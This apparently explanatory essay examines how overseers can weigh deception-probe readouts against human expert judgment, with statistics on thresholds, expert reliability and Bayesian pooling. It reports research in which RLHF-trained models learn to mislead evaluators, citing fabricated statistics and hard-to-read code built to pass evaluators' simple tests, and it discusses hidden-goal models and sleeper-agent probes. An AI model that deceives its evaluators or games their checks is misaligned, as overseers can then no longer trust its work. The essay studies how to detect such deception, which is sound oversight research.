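A threshold needs harmless cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a formula for the smallest number that can support a false positive rate of at most α with 95% confidence:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

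Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. If 5% of all harmless cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did would be 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. A 5% limit on the false-positive rate therefore takes 59 harmless cases, a 10% limit takes 29, and a 1% limit takes 299. In one of the paper's own tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 harmless cases were available, and the researchers chose not to set a threshold.

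The cases must also be independent, so ten replies from one conversation don't count as ten cases. Each reply is also another chance for a false alarm. If all ten are honest and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

An overseer needs deceptive cases, not just harmless ones, to measure how much deception the probe misses. With 40 deceptive cases and a catch rate of 90%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Checking calibration takes even more cases, because each range of scores needs its own. To estimate the share of deceptive answers in each of the earlier table's three groups to within ten percentage points, an overseer would need about 100 answers per group, or 300 in all.

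Building a probe takes far fewer cases than checking one. Sadhu and colleagues reached a within-domain AUROC of 0.939 with ten labelled pairs and 0.947 with twenty. An overseer with a few dozen cases could therefore train a new probe that ranks cases well in the disputed domain and still not know how often its alarms are false.

Labelled cases can also repair calibration through isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed among labelled cases with similar scores. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* to correct the confidence that models state in words. On questions from a hard mathematics competition, the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.28 expected from random numbers. After the correction it was 0.13. The method also works on a probe's scores, but it can't correct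 a probe that ranks cases wrongly, because it never reverses the order of two scores.

The labels used to check a probe, like those used to train it, must not come from the kind of judgment in dispute, so the second hospital needs biopsy results, not radiologists' opinions. For deception, the overseer needs cases confirmed by something other than a reader's impression, such as a log of what an agent did. There may be very few of these, and adding cases from models trained to lie would introduce another domain shift, between deliberately trained deception and deception that arises naturally.

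## How reliable expert judgment is

An overseer who asks for a probe's false positive rate should ask for the radiologist's too. Like the probe, she has an error rate, a range of cases on which she has practised and, if anyone has kept one, a calibration record. Researchers have measured the error rate on a large scale for some kinds of radiology. In 2017, Lehman and colleagues reported on about 1.7 million screening mammograms that 359 American radiologists had read. The radiologists flagged 87% of the women who received a cancer diagnosis within the next year, and 11% of the women who did not.

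Specialists who judge whether a model is lying rarely have figures like these, but an overseer could measure them. Like a probe, a specialist would have to assess 59 honest transcripts without flagging any as dishonest to show with 95% confidence that their false positive rate is below 5%. At ten minutes per transcript, that would take about ten hours.

People are also less consistent than linear probes. A person who sees the same case twice often reaches two different conclusions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's opinions, then tried both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians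 they imitated. Each formula was based only on how its clinician weighed the scales, and its advantage came from weighing them the same way every time.

Goldberg's formulas only predicted people's judgments, yet they were more accurate than those people. A malignancy probe trained on radiologists' opinions may likewise only predict those opinions, but it could still be right when a radiologist makes an uncharacteristic mistake. However, it would repeat any mistake that radiologists make consistently.

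### When experience becomes skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their account, intuition becomes skill under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that something the expert can observe reliably indicates what she is judging. She also needs long practice in that environment, with quick, unambiguous feedback.

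Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, though at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them. Some of the cues were not in the medical literature at the time, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An overseer should therefore not dismiss an expert's judgment just because she can't explain it.

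Experts can't learn reliable judgment from experience when a situation lacks regular cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts from experts and, 15 years later, found them no more accurate than the forecasts of untrained newspaper readers. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

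An expert's confidence is a poor guide to her skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he was convinced that he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so a few weak clues that agree can make an expert very confident.

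### Where experts do well and badly

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed the conflicting conclusions of research on experts to differences between the fields studied. Psychologists who study decisions had mostly examined experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly. Psychologists who study thinking had mostly examined experts whose subject matter stays constant, such as physicists, and found them impressive.

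Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, grain inspectors and photo interpreters. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was available and what they judged did not change. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under conditions researchers can specify.

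Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both the experts who perform well and those who perform poorly. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is the rule. It is hard for other people, and often for the experts themselves, to notice, because the same person with the same credentials makes both kinds of judgment. A software engineer who is excellent at finding bugs in a model's code may have no special ability to tell whether the model put them there on purpose.

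### Experts against formulas

In 1954, Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at college and the risk of violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

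In 2000, Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and clinicians' judgment with 136 studies, most of them from medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, neither was clearly better in 65, and the clinicians were better in eight. Formulas had a large advantage on tasks including predicting suicide attempts and detecting malingering, a form of deception in which people fake illness.

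Formulas also don't outperform experts at every task. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concluded that such rules are rarely superior to a doctor's judgment at diagnosis. Usually either the rule or the doctor missed fewer cases of disease, while the other raised fewer false alarms. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctor in any of the comparisons. Some of these differences may come from different thresholds for diagnosing disease, not from how well the rule or the doctor ranks patients. A doctor diagnosing a patient in the room also has better cues than a psychologist predicting what someone will do in five years.

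Kahneman and Klein interpret the record similarly. They see no evidence in these studies that clinicians overlooked strong cues. Formulas are better at finding weak cues and apply them consistently, which explains much of their advantage. Formulas also do better in highly predictable settings, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

The formulas in these studies predicted outcomes that somebody later observed, so their success doesn't automatically extend to a probe, even though a probe is also a formula. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing a person with a formula include a measurable outcome to fit it to, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. A malignancy probe trained on biopsy results could meet these requirements at the hospital that built it, but a deception probe trained on instructed lies and applied to a new model's spontaneous ones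 meets none of them well.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. That fact outweighs everything in the formula, so it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

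Radiologists have broken-leg cases too. Our radiologist may know that the patient had pneumonia six weeks ago, which can leave a shadow that looks like a growth. The model was given only the scan, so neither its representation nor any readout of it could take the pneumonia into account.

Experts tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. The best evidence comes from decisions where an expert can override a formula and the outcome shows which was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges who see a risk algorithm's recommendation when they decide on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to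 react less to facts that were merely dramatic.

People who assess honesty show a similar weakness. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with advice from an automatic detector. The detector alone had an AUROC of 0.90, but participants who saw its predictions reached only 0.76. They rejected confident accusations that they should have accepted. Participants with a nearly useless detector (0.54) scored 0.57, so their own judgment added very little in either case.

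Neither study used activation readouts or specialists in model behaviour, but they give an overseer a reason to ask what the expert knows that the instrument could not have detected. If the expert can name a specific fact that others can check, such as the pneumonia, her disagreement deserves far more weight than if the scan just looks benign to her.

### Feedback for the two kinds of expert

A radiologist has fairly regular patterns to learn from, since scans can often show how cancerous and harmless growths differ, but her feedback is uneven. If she calls a growth malignant, a biopsy usually follows and she may hear the result within days. If she calls it benign, there is usually no biopsy, and a missed cancer may appear years later at another hospital. She therefore learns much more about her false alarms than about her misses. The radiologist in our example called the growth benign, the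 verdict on which she gets the least correction. A hospital can partly fix this by tracking patients and showing her the outcomes, or by testing her on old scans with known results.

Someone who judges whether a model is deceptive is worse off in both cues and feedback. The cues may not exist, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal experiment, where practice could not have helped someone who read only the text. Where cues do exist, the reader seldom learns whether her verdict was right, because ordinary models come with no record of what they believed. Some of the feedback may also be misleading. A model accused of lying by a user may apologise whether or not it lied, and a reader who treats apologies as confessions will grow more confident in her suspicions.

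The task is also harder than finding mistakes. In their tests, Cooney and colleagues told the language model judging the transcripts to first work out what the assistant appeared to believe. A human reader has to make the same inference, and if she gets it wrong, her knowledge of the subject won't correct the error.

The specialist does have one advantage over the clinical psychologists on Shanteau's list, because she can put a model through the same situation a hundred times with one detail changed. Developers could also build practice sets from models with known secrets and tell readers immediately whether they were right. This would supply the missing feedback, though only on planted lies.

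### How well people judge model output

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) showed that a model's training can make even subject experts' judgment less reliable. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most popular way to finish training a model. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training rewards answers with high predicted ratings. This favours answers that people approve of, which are not always correct.

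The researchers asked people to judge answers from before and after such training without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, given the model's choice and its argument. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers trained the reading model twice, once on ratings of similar answers and once on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, a check similar to the evaluators' own.

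| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while their correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. On the programs, they put in slightly more effort after the models' training, taking 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests.

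Training made the models better at passing the checks people use. The reading model made up authoritative-sounding statistics and quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote code too tangled to follow easily, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests, which the code passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models misled people far less often.

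These models had 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had a few minutes each, so the exact rates mean little today. The mechanism still matters when a readout contradicts an expert, because training on human approval weakens the cues that experts rely on. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, this training makes the environment less regular in the areas where experts had learned its patterns.

The experiment did not favour readouts either, because an activation probe would not have warned the evaluators. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the sleeper-agent probe on their own models' wrong answers, and it did little better than guessing. They conclude that methods that catch deliberately planted flaws may fail on flaws that arise by accident. Another possible explanation is that the models believed their wrong answers, so a probe for bad intentions had nothing to find.

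More recently, the game *RogueAI* (2026) tested whether people in conversation with two AI agents could identify the deceptive one. Players picked the right agent 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier reached 75.6% using only how much each agent wrote and how often it used question marks, hedging words and ellipses. Even the rule "choose the agent that wrote fewer words" scored 60.8%. So the text contained usable cues, and the players missed most of them.

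The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because the classifier was trained on sessions labeled with the right answer. Its success suggests that people might improve with the same kind of feedback. But cues like these are superficial and could disappear with the next model, or with an instruction to write longer replies. The players were also not trained investigators, and specialists with more time and access to an agent's logs may do considerably better.

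Human judges have also long struggled to tell when other people are lying. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that classifiers working from language alone sometimes beat people at spotting lies, but rarely by enough for researchers to give up on human judges. The accuracy of automatic detection also varies with the material. In one study the paper describes, it was slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends but nearly 80% on real trials. An accuracy figure for human or automatic lie detection is therefore of little use to an overseer unless it comes with the kind of lie tested.

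### Judging an expert from outside

Often the overseer has no measured error rate for the expert and can't assess the disputed question alone. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers what a layperson in this position can reasonably do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson can use, and an overseer can look for each of them on the readout's side of the dispute too.

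| Evidence | For a human expert | For a readout |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well she answers the other side's points | Only from the people who built it |
| Agreement | How many other experts concur | Available, but other readouts may share its faults |
| Appraisals by other experts | Qualifications, ratings, references | Tests by outside researchers, but no equivalent of a medical licence |
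| Interests and biases | Who pays her, what she stands to lose | The same questions about the builder or seller |
| Track record | Past verdicts that anyone can now check | Available wherever confirmed cases exist |

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, she can infer that the first probably knows more. He admits that a smooth manner can produce the same impression. This test works badly for readouts. A probe's score comes with no argument, and a natural language autoencoder's paragraph can be fluent without being accurate. The overseer can instead ask the probe's builders whether they can answer the objection that it detects format or vocabulary.

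It is easy to overvalue agreement between experts. Suppose a radiologist calls 80 of 100 malignant growths and 20 of 100 benign ones malignant. A growth she calls malignant then has an 80% chance of being malignant. If a colleague endorses 90% of her verdicts without looking at the scans, he agrees with her on 72 of the 80 malignant growths and 18 of the 20 benign ones. The chance of malignancy is still 72 out of 90, or 80%, so his agreement adds no information. If he instead reads the scans himself, is equally accurate, and makes errors independently of hers, he agrees on 64 malignant growths and four benign ones, and the chance rises to 94%.

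Goldman states the requirement in general terms. If X already believes a hypothesis H, Y's agreement counts as extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

A guru's followers fail this test no matter how many there are. Five probes trained on the same labels may also fail it, because a mistake in the labels would affect them all. A second radiologist who reads the first one's report before looking at the scan may fail it too.

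Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover about an expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A probe has no financial interests, but the people who choose its training data, its threshold and which of its results to publish may have them. A developer that wants to release a model benefits if the probe flags no problems, while a company that sells monitoring benefits if it flags some. The developer's own safety specialist also has interests.

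Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A layperson who doesn't know the right answers may still be able to check one, because a question that only an expert can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. Very few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in its path can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, the hospital's managers can't read a scan, but they can read a pathologist's report and count how often the radiologist was right.

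*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgments in this way, and Goldman concedes that their position is often daunting. A juror, for instance, can't collect the track records of two expert witnesses. An overseer is usually better placed, because a hospital or developer can order tests.

A readout's clearest advantage is that its track record can be built after the fact. If an audit next year proves that a model lied today, the overseer can run today's probe on the saved transcript and see what score it would have given, as long as the same model is still available. The overseer can't do this with a person, who may by then have heard how the case ended. Radiologists and transcript readers therefore need to record each verdict and their confidence in it before the biopsy or audit results come back.

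## Combining a readout and an expert opinion as evidence

Suppose a specialist reads a transcript and judges that the model was honest, while a probe flags the same transcript as deceptive. An overseer who knows how often each is wrong can use Bayes' rule to combine the two assessments into one probability that the model was deceptive, rather than choosing between them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

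Let D mean that the model was deceptive, H that it was honest, and E some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each once the overseer has learned E:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

P(D | E) / P(H | E) = P(D) / P(H) × P(E | D) / P(E | H).

The left side is the odds of deception after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds). It equals the odds before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model was deceptive divided by its probability if the model was honest. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of deception, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

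With two pieces of evidence, the overseer applies the rule twice and uses the posterior odds from the first step as the prior odds for the second. If the two sources err independently, the ratios simply multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the readout × likelihood ratio of the opinion.

Suppose that 5% of transcripts of this kind are deceptive, so the prior odds are 5/95, or 0.053. The specialist catches 80% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly suspects 10% of honest ones. She therefore calls 20% of deceptive transcripts and 90% of honest ones "honest", so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Her verdict alone lowers the probability of deception to 1.2%.

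The probe catches 95% of deception. What its flag is worth depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Posterior odds | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 1.11 | 53% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 35% | 2.7 | 0.03 | 3% |

Counting transcripts shows where these numbers come from. In a set of 10,000 transcripts, 500 are deceptive and 9,500 are honest. The specialist clears 100 of the deceptive ones and 8,550 of the honest ones. The probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts she cleared. It also flags about 86 of the honest transcripts she cleared if its false positive rate is 1%, 855 if the rate is 10%, and nearly 3,000 if it is 35%.

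The specialist's skill and the probe's ability to catch lies are the same in every row. Whether the overseer should take the flag seriously therefore depends on the probe's false positive rate in this domain, which may be far from the published one. Even a rate of 35% is realistic for difficult material, since Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. In the 35% row, a flagged transcript that the specialist has cleared is less suspicious than one nobody has examined.

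The other numbers matter too, though the catch rate matters less. If the probe caught only 60% of deception, the 53% in the first row would become 41%. If instead only 1% of transcripts were deceptive, the 53% would become 18%.

A probe's score contains more information than its flag, but the overseer has to remove the base rate built into it. Suppose a score of 0.9 was well calibrated on data in which half the examples were deceptive. The score raised the odds of deception from 1:1 to 9:1, so its likelihood ratio is 9. With the 5% prior and the specialist's verdict, the probability of deception is about 10%, not 90%. This works only if deceptive and honest transcripts each still produce the same distribution of scores as in the original data.

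### When the error rates are uncertain

An overseer will rarely know the false positive rate exactly. Suppose the developer reports 1%. The overseer is 90% sure that this figure holds in the disputed domain, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate there is 35%.

Using the best guess of 1% gives a 53% probability of deception. Averaging the results for the two rates, 53% and 3%, gives 48%. Both answers are far too high. The correct method is to average the rates first:

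0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 35% = 4.4%.

The overseer's actual probability that the probe would flag an honest transcript is 0.044, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.044 = 21.6 and the probability of deception is 20%.

The answer of 48% is wrong because it leaves the overseer as confident in the 1% false positive rate after the flag as before it. The probe's disagreement with the specialist is evidence that the probe doesn't work in this domain. A probe that flags 35% of honest transcripts is much more likely than one that flags 1% to flag a transcript the specialist has cleared, so the flag raises the chance that this probe has the higher rate from 10% to 66%.

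A local test can reduce uncertainty about the false positive rate. Suppose the overseer initially considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, then runs the probe on m harmless transcripts and sees no flags. The expected false positive rate is then 1/(m + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. With ten transcripts, it is 8.3%, which makes the probability of deception 12% in the worked case. With 59, it falls to 1.6%, and the probability of deception rises to 40%. Few overseers would start out knowing so little, but the calculation shows how much a small test can add to the value of a flag.

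The overseer should also average over uncertainty in the specialist's error rates. If she is equally likely to miss 20% or 60% of deceptive transcripts, the overseer should use a miss rate of 40%. With the 1% probe, using 40% instead of 20% raises the probability of deception from 53% to 69%.

### Shared errors

Agreement between independent sources can matter even more for a rare condition than it did in the earlier example of the two radiologists. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy people. The patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease if one of them suspects it and an 83.1% chance if both do.

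The calculation assumes conditional independence: once you know whether the patient is ill, the doctor's verdict gives you no further information about the AI's. The two will still agree more often than chance, because both respond to the illness. They are conditionally dependent if they also tend to make the same mistakes. The overseer then has to replace the probe's likelihood ratio with one that takes the specialist's verdict into account:

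P(flag | deceptive, her verdict) / P(flag | honest, her verdict).

In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the probe had a 10% false positive rate. If nervous, hedging language makes the specialist suspicious and also triggers the probe, the probe might flag 570 of the 950 honest transcripts she wrongly suspects, whereas a probe whose errors were independent of hers would flag 95. The first probe would flag fewer of the other honest transcripts, so its overall false positive rate would still be 10%.

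| Specialist's verdict on flagged transcripts | Deceptive | Honest, if errors are independent | Probability of deception | Honest, if errors are shared | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 380 | 95 | 80% | 570 | 40% |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 10% | 380 | 20% |

When the specialist and the probe share false alarms, a transcript they both flag is half as likely to be deceptive, but one that only the probe flags is twice as likely to be. Most of the probe's false alarms now fall on transcripts that she also finds suspicious, so a flag on one she has cleared is less likely to be false. Shared misses lower the probability of deception when only the probe flags a transcript, but the effect here is small. Even if the 100 lies she misses included all 25 that the probe misses, that probability would fall only from 20% to 16%.

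An overseer who learns that a probe and an expert react to the same surface cues should therefore give their agreement less weight, and may have to give more weight to a probe's flag that the expert disputes.

### When the expert has seen the score

The expert's opinion also depends on the readout if she saw it before making up her mind. Suppose the flag leads the specialist to change her verdict to "deceptive" in half the cases where she would have said "honest". She now calls 90% of flagged deceptive transcripts deceptive, but also 55% of flagged honest ones. The likelihood ratio of her agreement with the flag therefore falls from 8 to about 0.9/0.55 = 1.6.

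Her disagreement with the readout is still as strong evidence as before. She says "honest" about 10% of flagged deceptive transcripts and 45% of flagged honest ones, so the ratio, 0.1/0.45, is still 0.22. This assumes she defers to the readout at random. If she disagrees mainly when she has a good reason, her "honest" is stronger evidence than it was.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes without. Seeing a prediction brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to it on average.

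The closeness of experts' judgments to the advice they receive doesn't show whether they follow only good advice or any advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that tested this. The investigators shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category, without telling the radiologists, and showed some of the advice before the radiologists had decided. An overseer could test a specialist the same way by altering a few probe scores, or avoid the problem by recording her verdict before she sees any scores.

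### Letting the expert combine the evidence

The radiology experiment is a reason against showing the specialist the score and letting her produce the final probability. The AI system had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88, but seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the system was unsure.

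To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would have b = d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. A specialist who weighed the 1% probe this way would put the probability of deception at 6% rather than 53%.

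The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake could make them worse off because it sometimes moved their judgment in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the prediction could not have done so by itself.

Amin and colleagues offer a way to picture the overlap. Suppose the specialist's opinion averages h equally good cues and the probe's score averages a. The overlap λ is the share of the probe's cues that she already has. In their model, the score is worth as much to her as

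(1 − λ)² / (1/a − λ²/h)

new cues. If she has 40 cues and the probe has 30, of which 15 are also hers, then λ is 0.5 and the score is worth about nine new cues. It isn't worth 15, because she can't separate the new cues from the old ones inside a single number. If she treats the score as independent, she will be as confident as if she had 70 cues when she has the equivalent of 49. With enough overlap, Amin and colleagues find, a weak but informative AI makes her decisions worse than no AI at all.

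### Probes trained on expert labels

The specialist and the probe also share errors if specialists labeled the probe's training data. The probe can still be more accurate than those specialists, just as Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the experts whose judgments they were fitted to.

If five specialists each label a transcript correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is correct 94% of the time. A probe can gain accuracy in the same way even if each transcript has only one label, because four in five labels across similar transcripts are correct and the probe's fitted direction follows the majority.

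This fails when the specialists share a mistake. If they tend to read blunt refusals as evasive, and each labels honest refusals correctly only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Collecting more labels will make the probe reproduce the mistake more closely.

Agarwal and colleagues scored their radiologists against a standard that relies on experts' errors cancelling out. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so they averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. They cite a result by Wallsten and Diederich that such averages are highly informative as long as the experts are median-unbiased, meaning they err high as often as low. The AI system beat 78% of the radiologists in the sense that its answers were closer than theirs to the panel's opinion. If chest specialists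 share a false belief, the AI system scores better by matching it.

When a probe trained on other specialists' labels contradicts our specialist, the disagreement is evidence that those specialists would have judged the transcript differently. If the probe was trained on her own labels, the disagreement suggests that she has departed from her usual practice, either through carelessness or because she noticed something unusual.

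### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Sometimes the overseer has no error rates at all, only a probability from the expert and another from the readout. Combining several probabilities into one is called opinion pooling. The linear pool is a weighted average. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, so for two sources with odds o₁ and o₂ it gives

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this as averaging the evidence that each source has.

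The choice matters a lot in the worked case. With a 1% false positive rate, the probe's flag alone raises the probability of deception from the 5% prior to 83%. The specialist's verdict alone lowers it to 1.2% if she says "honest" and raises it to 30% if she says "deceptive". The table compares the results of pooling these figures with equal weights to the correct answer for independent sources.

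| Method | She says "honest" (1.2% and 83%) | She says "deceptive" (30% and 83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 42% | 56% |
| Logarithmic pool | 19% | 59% |
| Bayes' rule | 53% | 98% |

Neither pool can give a result above the higher of the two probabilities, so neither can reach the 98% that two independent warnings justify. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the problem to the condition that when everybody gives the same probability, the pool should give it too. This is reasonable if everyone has the same information. But if several climate experts start from a much lower probability and each reach 90% using separate private evidence, their combined evidence supports more than 90%.

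Dietrich and List recommend multiplying when the sources have private information. If two sources share a prior, the overseer multiplies their posterior odds and divides by the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once. This gives the figures in the last row. The averaging methods suit sources that have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently, such as two specialists reading one transcript.

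The main argument for the linear pool is a theorem that Aczél and Wagner and, separately, McConway proved around 1980. When there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that meets two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities that individuals assign to that event, and if they all assign the same probability, the pool must keep it. One benefit is that nobody can change the pooled probability of deception by adding other questions to the list. Dietrich and List think this argument justifies linear pooling as a fair procedure for a group, but not as a way to find the truth.

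The main result against linear pooling comes from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), which proves that a fixed linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident, and more so the more the forecasts disagree. This is a problem for an overseer, who needs the pool precisely when the sources disagree. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, says the same tendency can help if the sources are overconfident. Linear pooling may therefore suit a probe whose outputs are too close to 0 and 1.

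An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that the result is the same whether the overseer updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the specialist says "honest", the probe flags the transcript, and an investigator then finds a log entry that is four times as likely if the model was deceptive. If the overseer pools linearly and then updates, the probability of deception is 75%. If the overseer updates each source's probability first and then pools linearly, it is 50%. The logarithmic pool gives 49% either way, because the log entry adds the same amount to each source's log odds as to the pooled log odds. With a linear pool, someone could influence the result by choosing when to reveal the log entry.

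Logarithmic pooling also gives confident sources more influence, which helps only if their confidence is justified. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) considers one expert who gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another who gives it 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. If both experts are calibrated, 3% is more sensible, since the first has strong evidence and the second has none. But an uncalibrated probe that outputs 0.001 for every unfamiliar text would have the same influence, and a probability of exactly zero would outweigh any opposing opinion.

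An overseer with a record of past cases can use it to fit a combination instead of choosing a pooling rule in advance. Agarwal and colleagues calculated their ideal combination by logistic regression, with the radiologist's estimate and the AI's prediction as inputs and the panel's verdict as the outcome. The fitted weights adjust for overlap between the sources. This method requires cases in which the overseer knows both verdicts and the truth, so separate accuracy figures for the probe and the expert are not enough. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that without such joint data, no method can guarantee a combination better than each source alone, except under restrictive conditions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that an overseer can guarantee an improvement without knowing exactly how good each source is, provided the AI tends to be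 right where the human is wrong.

### When agreement between different methods counts

An overseer who can't settle a dispute with one readout may try several. Philosophers of science call a result robust if different methods all produce it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains the appeal of robustness with a calculation. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that they all fail is pᵐ. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail in 0.8% of cases.

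Wimsatt also warns of illusory robustness, where the methods only seem independent. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Twelve mathematical models had indicated that it was rarely important. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower individual selection. Wade also found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them. Wimsatt notes that supporters of group selection had built some of the models, so the agreement did not come from a shared wish to dismiss it.

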